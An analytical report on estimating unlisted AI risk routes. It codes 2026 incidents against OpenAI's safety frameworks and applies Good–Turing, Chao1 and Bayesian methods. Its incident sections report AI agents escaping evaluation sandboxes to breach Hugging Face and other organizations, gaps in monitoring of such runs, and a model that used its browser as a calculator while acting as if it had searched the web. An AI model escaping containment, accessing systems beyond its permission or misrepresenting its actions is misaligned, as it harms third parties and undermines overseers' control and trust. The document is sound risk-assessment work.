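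Under Version 2, OpenAI measures its models and prepares safeguards for three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk counts as plausible only if someone can identify a causal pathway to the harm. These criteria are sensible for deciding what to test, but a catch-all category can never meet them, because nobody can identify a pathway they have not thought of.

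OpenAI kept parts of the older approach. It planned to review the framework at least once a year, and it created five "research" categories for risks that it did not yet understand well enough to track. Its security testing was meant to protect against "unknown vulnerabilities" as well as known ones. But its standard for judging safeguards against misuse and misbehaving models was that they address "all plausible known vectors".

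OpenAI published another list, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in described below. OpenAI (2026) said the document showed how the company complied with laws in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to "foreseeable and material risks" under four headings: cyber offense, chemical to nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These are almost the same as the hypothetical agency's four original entries. OpenAI committed to reassess the document at least once every 12 months and to consider incidents elsewhere in the industry when it did. The document describes how OpenAI identifies risks but includes no step for finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

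The 2023 commitment no longer appears in the published text, though OpenAI may have continued the work internally. The original search probably would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, because the team was looking for new risk categories and what went wrong was a variant of a category OpenAI already had.

### Five incidents at two grains

The coding here is this report's own, and no second coder has checked it. It uses version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was still applying on 1 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The five incidents, in general terms, are these:

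- **The espionage campaign.** In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of a hacking campaign.
- **The Hugging Face break-in.** In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later established that the agents ran on its own models, which it had been testing internally on a benchmark.
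- **The Anthropic evaluation breaches.** Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real-world systems during evaluations, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The evaluations had been set up incorrectly.
- **The Medicare case.** This incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance program.
- **The maintainer case.** The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described pressure on the maintainer of an open-source software project in an August 2026 report.

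None of these is known to have come close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like the nuclear precursors, they stopped short of disaster. The check therefore covers only whether the route was on the list.

The broad entries are "autonomous cyberattack" and "social engineering", which means deceiving or pressuring people to get access or cooperation. The narrow entries also include where the attack starts, for example with an outsider who misuses a model or with a developer's test of its own model.

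| Incident | Broad grain | Narrow grain |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Listed | Listed (an outsider misused a model) |
| Hugging Face break-in | Listed | Unlisted (the developer's own evaluation) |
| Anthropic evaluation breaches | Listed | Unlisted (the developer's own evaluation) |
| Medicare case | Listed | Not enough information |
| Maintainer case | Listed | Not enough information |

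The broad codes are easy to defend. In April 2025, OpenAI tracked whether a model could automate cyberattacks from start to finish. It also had a research category, "Long-range Autonomy", for the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". That category explicitly included social engineering, so the maintainer case counts as listed even though OpenAI had removed persuasion. An analyst who looked only at the three tracked categories could easily have coded the case as unlisted.

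The last two incidents are uncoded at the narrow grain because a general description does not show whether they began with a developer's test. The unlisted rate is 2 in 3 without them, and between 2 in 5 and 4 in 5 with them, depending on how they are coded. At the broad grain, the rate is zero.

The narrow rate also depends on the counting rule. Anthropic's models breached three organizations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The table counts these breaches as one event, much as the agency counts a campaign once. Counting each organization separately would raise the narrow rate from 2 in 3 to 4 in 5.

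A logical division of risks does not have this omission. One scheme in the MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A model that attacks another company during a pre-release test fits easily into that scheme.

### Whether OpenAI had listed its own evaluations

The two "unlisted" codes are open to challenge. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that models able to get past monitoring or sandboxes (sealed computing environments that limit what a program can reach) could undermine its ability to control every other risk. It listed limits on internet access among its possible safeguards, and gave an attempt to escape a container, a similar environment, as an example of evidence that a model was not following instructions. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness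 Framework* praised the new version for giving prominence to the risk of misaligned models inside the company, but called the proposed safeguards inadequate.

The agency's rule counts an event as listed even when the planned defense failed, so a second coder could reasonably argue that the break-in was listed because sandboxes were meant to stop models from escaping.

The argument for classifying the Hugging Face break-in as "unlisted" starts with OpenAI's 2025 framework, which treated evaluations as a way to measure danger. To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI planned to test versions that almost never refused dangerous requests and to give them the best available tools. Testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses every request, but a version that almost never refuses lacks one of the main defenses. The models that broke into Hugging Face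 all had what OpenAI called "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

OpenAI's framework also tied its safeguards to other stages of a model's development and deployment. For a model rated "High" in cybersecurity, the second-highest level still in use, it required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" and safeguards against misuse before external release. A High model needed security controls during development, but only a model rated "Critical", the top level, needed the full safeguards that early. OpenAI said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in, High. The framework therefore did not clearly require the full safeguards for a test of that model.

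The monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The attack came from outside the work OpenAI had considered riskiest, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

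The changes OpenAI made afterwards are the best evidence for keeping the narrow entry separate, because an attack that starts in an evaluation turned out to need different defenses. OpenAI's defenses against outsiders who misuse a model included refusals, identity checks and account bans. None of these helps when the developer has reduced the model's refusals and there is no outside user. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring for all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI reported that it had cut its training clusters off from the live internet and concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

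"Unlisted" seems a slightly better code than "listed" for the Hugging Face break-in. If the second coder marked both evaluation cases as listed, the narrow rate would fall from 2 in 3 to zero.

The case for "listed" is stronger under the May 2026 list, in which OpenAI defined loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls. OpenAI also said it ran models in sandboxes that restricted outgoing connections by default. However, it put that measure in a row about insider threats, alongside employee screening, and still discussed evaluations only as a way to measure risk.

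The code for Anthropic's breaches is also less certain because the check compares Anthropic's tests with OpenAI's list, even though Anthropic had its own safety policy. Judging fairly what Anthropic had overlooked would require using the version of that policy in force at the time.

### Why two in three is not a usable rate

Only three incidents are fully coded. If they were a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the unlisted rate would run from about 9 to 99 percent.

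These incidents are not a random sample either, and the way they became public probably affected the mix. OpenAI traced the July break-in to its own models only after Hugging Face had detected and disclosed the intrusion. Anthropic reported its breaches after OpenAI's disclosure, as Axios noted. When one company announces a new kind of failure, others have a reason to search their records for it, so a route may appear several times soon after its discovery. That repetition makes the unlisted rate look too high. The rate also leaves out routes that nobody has thought to look for, which makes it look too low.

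Hindsight is also a problem, because whoever wrote the table's narrow entry, "the developer's own evaluation", already knew about the break-in. An analyst working in April 2025 might have divided cyberattacks by target or by the attacker's skill, and every incident might then have counted as listed. The difference in defenses is a good reason to prefer the division used here, but OpenAI's response made that difference much easier to see.

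We also cannot estimate *r*, the relative harm of unlisted events, from these incidents, because none was a catastrophe and nobody has published comparable damage figures for all five. Without *r*, we cannot calculate a residual share from them either.

The agency should therefore leave its own unlisted rate at 15 percent, but it can still use the check to improve its list. The next dated version should have an entry for attacks that begin in an AI developer's own tests, with isolation and monitoring of those tests as the planned defense. For every existing entry, the agency should also ask who else runs the same model and which safeguards they have turned off. Asking this could have exposed the gap before July 2026 without anyone having to imagine a new category of risk.

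### What a proper test would need

A proper test would start with several risk lists from companies, governments and independent researchers, all saved before the period under study. Each risk would be listed with its planned defense. Most published lists do not link risks to defenses clearly enough, so coding the Hugging Face break-in depends on a close reading of which safeguards applied at which stage.

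The incidents would have to come from a source that includes them regardless of their news value, and mandatory reports to regulators are the most promising one. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI describes how it decides whether the law requires it to report a safety incident. If regulators gave researchers every report, the researchers would at least have a consistent denominator. They would still miss incidents that nobody detected, and they would need a lower damage threshold than OpenAI's to have any incidents to count.

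The two coders should not know which incidents really happened. The organizers could remove names and dates and mix the real cases with similarly plausible invented ones. Coders who had followed the news would still recognize some real cases, so the organizers should ask which ones and report those results separately.

Estimating the share of incidents that were not on the lists would also take many more incidents. If the true share is about 20 percent, researchers need roughly 60 independent incidents to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, and about 250 to get within 5. Several breaches with a single cause would add much less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

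OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and the next version will almost certainly cover evaluations. As with Verizon's rewritten breach patterns, a good fit to past incidents such as the July break-in would prove little, because the new version will be written after them. The first useful evidence will come from incidents that occur after its release.

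## Estimating missing routes from the rate of new discoveries

Planners can also use past incidents to estimate what they have missed. If many kinds of incident have happened only once, there are probably others that have not happened yet. Applied to the agency's record, this reasoning gives about a 15 percent chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The method assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when AI models keep changing and attackers can choose their route.

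### Kinds seen only once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next event will be of a kind never seen before is

*P*(new) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of events so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Of the 14 kinds in the agency's record of 40 incidents, six occurred once, three occurred twice, and the other five account for the remaining 28 incidents. The estimate is therefore 6/40, or 15 percent.

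This works because, if the 40 incidents were shuffled, the last one would be of a new kind only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 6 of the 40. This is the chance of a new kind after 39 incidents, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the method to language models' training data, shows that this excess is at most 1/*n*, or 2.5 percentage points for the agency.

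Chance is a bigger problem. The same paper gives a margin of error that holds however common or rare the different kinds are. With 40 incidents, the margin at 95 percent confidence is about 83 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 2,600 incidents. A less cautious approximation, which works best with large samples, gives the agency a range of roughly 0 to 31 percent.

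A kind of incident is "new" here if it is absent from the record, even if the agency has already listed it. Suppose five kinds appeared for the first time in the later 20 incidents, and these were the three unlisted routes and two that the agency had listed before they happened. New kinds then made up 25 percent of those incidents and unlisted routes 15 percent. If the agency adds every route to its list once it occurs, any unlisted incident must also be of a new kind, so the Good–Turing estimate is a rough ceiling on the unlisted rate.

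The estimate of 6/40 equals the unlisted rate of 3/20, but the match is weak confirmation. The three incidents the list missed also account for three of the six kinds seen once, so the two figures rest partly on the same evidence.

### How many kinds are missing

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the total number of kinds. It also uses *f*₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

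total kinds ≥ kinds seen + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 14 + 6² / (2 × 3) = 20.

The formula follows if all the rare kinds are equally common, each occurring λ times on average in 40 incidents. The numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice would then be roughly in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. Six kinds seen once and three seen twice give a λ of 1, so six kinds have not been seen. If some kinds are much rarer than others, more than six are probably missing, because the rarest seldom appear in the record.

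The number of missing kinds is different from their share of the risk. If 6 of 20 kinds are missing and each missing kind has a 1 in 40 chance of being the next incident, they make up 30 percent of the kinds but only 15 percent of incidents. Six hundred missing kinds with a chance of 1 in 4,000 each would also account for 15 percent of incidents. The number of missing kinds helps the agency judge how much a search might still find, but their share of incidents matters more for the budget. Neither figure includes damage, so the agency still needs *r*, the relative harm of unlisted events, to calculate *u*.

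### Comparing two red teams

Red teams, groups of testers who try to make a system cause harm, can look for routes before an incident happens. If the agency hires two teams, it can compare their lists to estimate how many routes both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

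Suppose the first team finds 15 routes, the second finds 12, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 15 routes, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the routes that exist, the total is

15 × 12 / 6 = 30.

The teams found 21 different routes between them, so about 9 are still missing.

This estimate only works if the teams search independently. If both start from the same published attacks, their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. An overlap of 10 would give a total of 18, only one more than the 17 routes the teams found. If the agency assigns them different areas, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's composition, its instructions and the model's access to tools can significantly change what it finds. The agency should therefore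 give both teams the same instructions and access, recruit them from different backgrounds, and keep them apart until they finish.

Even independent teams tend to find the same easy routes. If there are 10 obvious routes that every team finds and 40 obscure ones that each team has a 10 percent chance of finding, each team will find about 14 routes, and two teams will have about 10 in common. The formula will then estimate a total of about 19 routes, when there are actually 50. The agency should treat the result as a minimum.

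### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers have to decide when to stop looking for flaws. In *fuzzing*, a program generates huge numbers of inputs and runs them through the software to see whether any cause a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and each path through the software's code as a species. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will take a new path. This is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose a new vulnerability, because an input that did so would also count as a new species. Böhme used this limit to assess residual risk, the danger that remains when testing stops without finding anything.

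He ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and found no crashes.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,100 | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | Not given | Not given | 99.7% |

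After a day, the fuzzer needed about 15 minutes to find each new path, so a tester might reasonably have stopped. But Böhme's Chao1 estimate of the total number of paths was less stable. The 12-hour figures imply about 6,400 paths and the 24-hour figures about 5,200. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low. The 12-hour estimate was probably too high, since chance and changing conditions can push even Chao1's "lower bound" above the true number.

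Across six programs and a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found that the estimates had reasonably low bias. Their main weakness is that many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and try variations on them, so the chance of finding a particular flaw rises over time. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo test, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7 percent of the code by the 15-minute mark, but it reached 83.3 percent.

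Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that when a fuzzer learns as it runs, estimators designed for fuzzers that do not learn will substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. Human attackers also learn from earlier attempts, so the agency's estimate could be too low for the same reason.

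### Estimates of unseen AI failures

The closest application to AI is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the chance that an AI agent's next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not seen. Developers can define "unseen" in several ways. Under one definition, which is very close to the agency's coding rule, a failure is unseen if the existing fixes would not have prevented it.

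A developer who checks the estimate after every session may stop during a lucky streak. Li and colleagues avoid this with a method based on betting. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a session revealing a new kind of failure is below 10 percent. Each session without one multiplies the money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the chance is exactly 10 percent, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If it stays at 10 percent or higher, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the gambler has $20 and be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 10 percent.

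They tested the full method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. They repeatedly drew sessions from this set so they could compare their estimates with the true answer. The chance of a new kind of failure started at around 15 percent and fell slowly. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance was below 10 percent.

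That 10 percent is a share of all sessions, including successful ones. Every failure is new at the start, so the initial 15 percent is also the overall failure rate. When the chance that a session fails in a new way has fallen to 10 percent, two-thirds of failures are still new. The agency's 15 percent is a share of incidents, so it is not comparable to the 10 percent.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) searched for new kinds of failure more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. Their study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They knew of only one significant new kind of misbehavior in that period, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Their audit would have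 caught it before release. For a later model, GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 cases, and they found none.

The predicted rate of calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulation and the real service. Rare failures are also hard to catch in simulation. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

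In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each request for dangerous information, even if it would almost always refuse. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the worst case among many more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method could help the agency correct the probability of a listed route it has underestimated, but testers have to name the harmful behavior before they can measure it.

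### How failed assumptions show up in the data

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that incidents are independent. Copycats violate this assumption. If ten other groups copy an attack that had happened only once, the agency's estimate falls from 15 percent (6/40) to 10 percent (5/50), although the number of undiscovered routes has not changed. When attacks are copied, incidents of the same kind will appear close together in time in the data.

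An attacker who avoids known kinds of attack violates the same assumption but leaves a different pattern. Old kinds stop soon after the agency hardens against them, and new kinds keep appearing once each. The estimate will be too low because it averages over a period when attackers were less selective, so the agency needs a separate correction. The agency can check for this pattern by looking at where the kinds seen once fall in the record. If five of its six were in the later 20 incidents, that would be suspicious but not conclusive, since chance alone would put at least five there about 9 percent of the time.

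New AI capabilities can produce a similar cluster of recent kinds because they violate the assumption of stable conditions. In this case the old kinds may continue, while the new ones begin soon after a model's release. For example, Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) notes that models handling images and sound give attackers more ways in. A new model can also remove failures. In tests reported in *ProbeAgent* (2026), replacing GLM-5 with GLM-5.2 in the same agent software cut the number of distinct groups of failures from 35 to 6. The agency should therefore make a separate estimate for each generation of models, even though each will rest on fewer incidents.

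Unequal reporting is harder to detect, because unreported incidents can't be counted. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes AI harms as systemically underreported and argues that public databases probably give a reasonable lower bound on most forms of harm. They do not give a lower bound on the share of incidents that are of new kinds. Journalists may ignore the fiftieth voice-cloning scam. If the agency's record lacks 40 incidents of such familiar kinds, its estimate is too high, and the correct one is 6/80, or 7.5 percent. If victims fail to recognize unfamiliar attacks, the estimate will instead be too low. The agency can check for unequal reporting by looking for kinds of incident that are common in one source, such as mandatory reports, but absent from another, such as the news.

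The coders must also decide consistently which incidents belong to the same kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good–Turing and Chao1 to text from language models, warns that counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the number seen once. A single decision to merge or split kinds changes both of the agency's estimates:

| Coding decision | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Good–Turing | Chao1 |
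|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two kinds seen once | 13 | 4 | 4 | 10% | 15 |
| Original coding | 14 | 6 | 3 | 15% | 20 |
| Split one kind seen twice | 15 | 8 | 2 | 20% | 31 |

The agency's two coders should therefore also sort the incidents into kinds, and the agency should calculate both estimates from each coder's version. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose another check for software tests, grouping the same results into longer or shorter time periods to see whether the estimated total changes. The agency could count the months in which each kind occurred, then repeat the calculation with quarters. If the two estimated totals differ by much more than chance would explain, at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

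## Combining the evidence into a number or a range

The agency has several estimates of its unlisted rate, *v*. Its own record and the rate of new discoveries both give about 15 percent, its experts gave 30 percent, and the nuclear record gives 20 to 30 percent. Together they suggest that about 17 percent of future incidents will come by unlisted routes and will cause about 29 percent of the harm. The estimate for harm is much less certain, because the agency knows little about how harmful unlisted incidents are.

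### Whether the unimagined can have a probability

Some philosophers would reject any figure for the probability of unimagined routes of attack. In Bayesian philosophy of science, a person gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. The probabilities must add up to 1, so if the truth may be something nobody has proposed, some probability has to go to "none of these". Abner Shimony called this remaining hypothesis the catch-all in 1970, and Bostrom later used the term for threats to humanity.

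*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) reconstructs the objection to assigning a probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. People judge a hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence. A physicist in the 1890s could compare two classical theories this way, but could not check the fit of a theory that nobody had written down. Wesley Salmon wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability", and he and Shimony preferred to calculate probabilities only among the hypotheses under discussion.

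That solution works for a physicist choosing between two theories, but not for an agency setting a budget. The agency could still say that cyberattack is twice as likely as mass manipulation, but not how much money to hold back from both for routes no one has imagined. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, defends using rough and contested probabilities in such cases, because people have to choose when doing nothing is itself an option, and they have no better basis for the choice.

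De Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing its content. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something else, without being able to say what. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they held. This problem of "unconceived alternatives" is evidence that the catch-all can be large, though people often cite it as a reason for doubt about the catch-all. *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives* applies similar reasoning to criminal trials, where jurors may have to weigh the evidence that some innocent explanation exists even though nobody has thought of it.

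I find de Canson's reply convincing as far as it goes.

 It shows that evidence about a catch-all can exist, though not that 20 incidents are enough of it.

Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* distinguishes an "objective" catch-all from a "subjective" one. The objective catch-all would contain every way the world might be that a person has not considered, and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of it. The subjective catch-all stands only for what the person suspects is missing, and past surprises can guide its probability. The agency needs only the subjective kind, because its coders can check each incident against the frozen list.

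Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar geoengineering, which means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A government might favor it in every scenario it can describe but still reject it because of the ones it can't. Suppose the plan is worth +10 in the listed scenarios and −60 in the catch-all, which covers all the unlisted ones. The government should go ahead only if the catch-all's probability is below 1 in 7, or about 14 percent.

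People's choices can also reveal that they give the catch-all some probability. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) gives the example of a patient who would bet that a new drug is more likely to work than an old one, but takes the old one anyway. Those choices would conflict if success and failure were the only possible outcomes, but they make sense if she thinks the new drug is more likely to have a side effect nobody has yet seen.

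### Adding the agency's record to older ones

The agency can combine its evidence using a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Its two numbers work much like counts of unlisted and listed incidents. Beta(2, 8) is equivalent to ten incidents, two of them unlisted, and has a mean of 2/10, or 20 percent. The agency uses it as a *prior*, a starting estimate that represents other fields' experience.

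The prior's mean of 20 percent is at the low end of the nuclear rates and within the range of Verizon's older breach patterns. The prior has the weight of only ten incidents, even though the nuclear record alone contains far more events, because reactor assessments differ from the agency's list in ways that could push the rate up or down. A 95 percent interval for Beta(2, 8) runs from about 3 to 48 percent, so the prior rules out very little.

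Three of the agency's 20 later incidents were unlisted and 17 were listed. It adds these to the two numbers:

Beta(2 + 3, 8 + 17) = Beta(5, 25), with a mean of 5/30, or 16.7 percent.

The 95 percent interval is now about 6 to 32 percent. If the agency had instead given full weight to Travers's 14 omissions among about 74 precursors, the mean would have been 18 percent. The interval would have been much narrower, but only because the agency would have treated reactor faults as if they were AI incidents.

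The discovery-rate estimate of 15 percent can serve only as a check, because it rests partly on the same incidents. Counting its 6 in 40 as new evidence would give Beta(11, 59) and narrow the interval to about 8 to 25 percent, even though the agency had learned nothing new.

The experts' estimate of 30 percent is also hard to treat as separate evidence, because they had probably read about many of the same incidents. The agency can instead use it as an alternative prior and see how much the result changes.

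### From a share of incidents to a share of harm

To turn *v* into the residual share, *u*, the agency also needs the harm ratio, *r*. If *r* is 2, the earlier formula gives

*u* = (0.167 × 2) / (0.167 × 2 + 0.833) ≈ 0.29.

The interval for *v* becomes an interval for *u* of about 11 to 48 percent.

An *r* of 2 is a judgment. The nuclear precursors gave 2.5 or 6.3, depending on the counting rule. But *r* could also be below 1, because planners tend to list the worst things they can think of. The agency's list includes engineered pandemics, and most of the attack routes it has missed may be less destructive.

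| Prior for *v* | *v* after the agency's record | *u* if *r* = 0.5 | *u* if *r* = 1 | *u* if *r* = 2 | *u* if *r* = 6.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the list: Beta(0.5, 9.5), mean 5% | 12% | 6% | 12% | 21% | 45% |
| Every rate equally likely: Beta(1, 1), mean 50% | 18% | 10% | 18% | 31% | 58% |
| Other fields, low weight: Beta(2, 8), mean 20% | 17% | 9% | 17% | 29% | 56% |
| Other fields, ten times the weight: Beta(20, 80), mean 20% | 19% | 11% | 19% | 32% | 60% |
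| Expert panel: Beta(3, 7), mean 30% | 20% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 61% |

When *r* is 2, the residual share ranges from 21 to 33 percent across these very different priors. Changing *r* while keeping the agency's own prior moves the share from 9 to 56 percent. Better damage figures therefore matter more than arguments about the prior, so the agency should record the damage from every incident it codes.

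The estimates also depend on how the incidents are coded. The coders' original judgments were consistent with two to four unlisted incidents, which would put *v* between 13 and 20 percent and *u* between 24 and 33 percent if *r* is 2.

### When the range changes a decision

Whether the agency needs the whole range depends on what it is deciding. Suppose it could buy emergency equipment that would prevent 0.5 percent of the harm from unlisted routes and none of the harm from listed ones. With $10 billion of expected harm and a *u* of 29 percent, the equipment would prevent about $14 million of harm. At 11 percent it would prevent $5.5 million, and at 48 percent, $24 million.

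| Price | *u* needed to justify it | Using 29% | Using the range of 11–48% | Planning for the worst case in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% | Buy | Buy at every value | Buy |
| $10 million | 20% | Buy | Depends on the value | Buy |
| $16 million | 32% | Do not buy | Depends on the value | Buy |
| $25 million | 50% | Do not buy | Do not buy at any value | Do not buy |

At $5 million or $25 million, the agency can stop arguing about *u*. At $10 million, a single estimate is enough if the agency must decide today and cares only about average results. The range is useful if the agency can wait, rent the equipment for a year or pay for better evidence first.

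At a price of $16 million, the decision depends on the agency's attitude to risk. The agency would buy under a worst-case rule, but not under a rule that minimizes its largest possible regret, because buying could waste $10.5 million while refusing could forgo only $8 million. Neither rule requires an estimate of which values in the range are more likely.

Both rules still need the range. De Canson notes that the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn would give the catch-all an indefinite probability or none at all. If the agency accepted no limit on *u*, its worst case would be 100 percent, and it would pay up to $50 million for this equipment, half its budget. So a planner who refuses to estimate the catch-all can end up spending far more on it than the evidence supports.

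### How insurers allow for events not in their data

Insurers face a similar problem when they set aside money for future claims. The European Solvency II rules require them to average over all possible outcomes, including ones that have never occurred. Dreksler, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers*, explain that this goes beyond ordinary accounting, which covers only what is reasonably foreseeable. Insurers therefore add an allowance, or *loading*, for "events not in data".

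Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2016) prefers the phrase "events not in data" to the older "extreme events" because an event can be missing from the data without being extreme or rare. An insurer with five years of records may have no record of an event that happens once every ten years.

Insurers can choose among many methods. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, recommended a "truncated statistical approach" in its 2011 guidance, according to *ENID Loading* (Kirk and Krvavych, 2016). The insurer assumes that its past claims leave out the worst part of the full range of outcomes. It estimates the missing part, then compares the average outcome with and without it.

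For example, suppose an insurer's claims average $100 million a year, but its data represent only the best 99 years in 100. If the missing year would cost $1 billion, the true average is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000, or $109 million, and the loading is 9 percent. If the missing year would cost $300 million, the loading is only 2 percent. If the data leave out one year in 20 and each of those years costs $1 billion, the loading is 45 percent. The result depends on how often the missing years occur and how much they cost, and the insurer cannot test either assumption with its own data.

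A loading is a percentage of the harm already counted, while *u* is a percentage of the total, so the agency's *u* of 29 percent is equivalent to a 40 percent loading on its listed harm. As with NASA's margins, only part of a loading covers unlisted routes. A loading also covers listed routes that are missing from the agency's data, such as using AI to start a pandemic, which nobody has done.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

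An estimate can also fail because someone made a mistake in producing it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only if its argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*)*P*(not *A*).

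Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance in that case, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes one in a million. The reader's overall estimate would then be about a thousand times higher than the report's.

Assuming only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is fairly generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. They divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted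 4 to 8.

The main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the chance of a collider producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there is a 0.3 percent chance that the argument fails somewhere. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. When an estimate is that small, the chance of a mistake in the argument matters far more than the estimate. A flaw in the argument does not necessarily mean the danger is greater. When two researchers found and corrected a gap in an earlier collider argument, their new limit on the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

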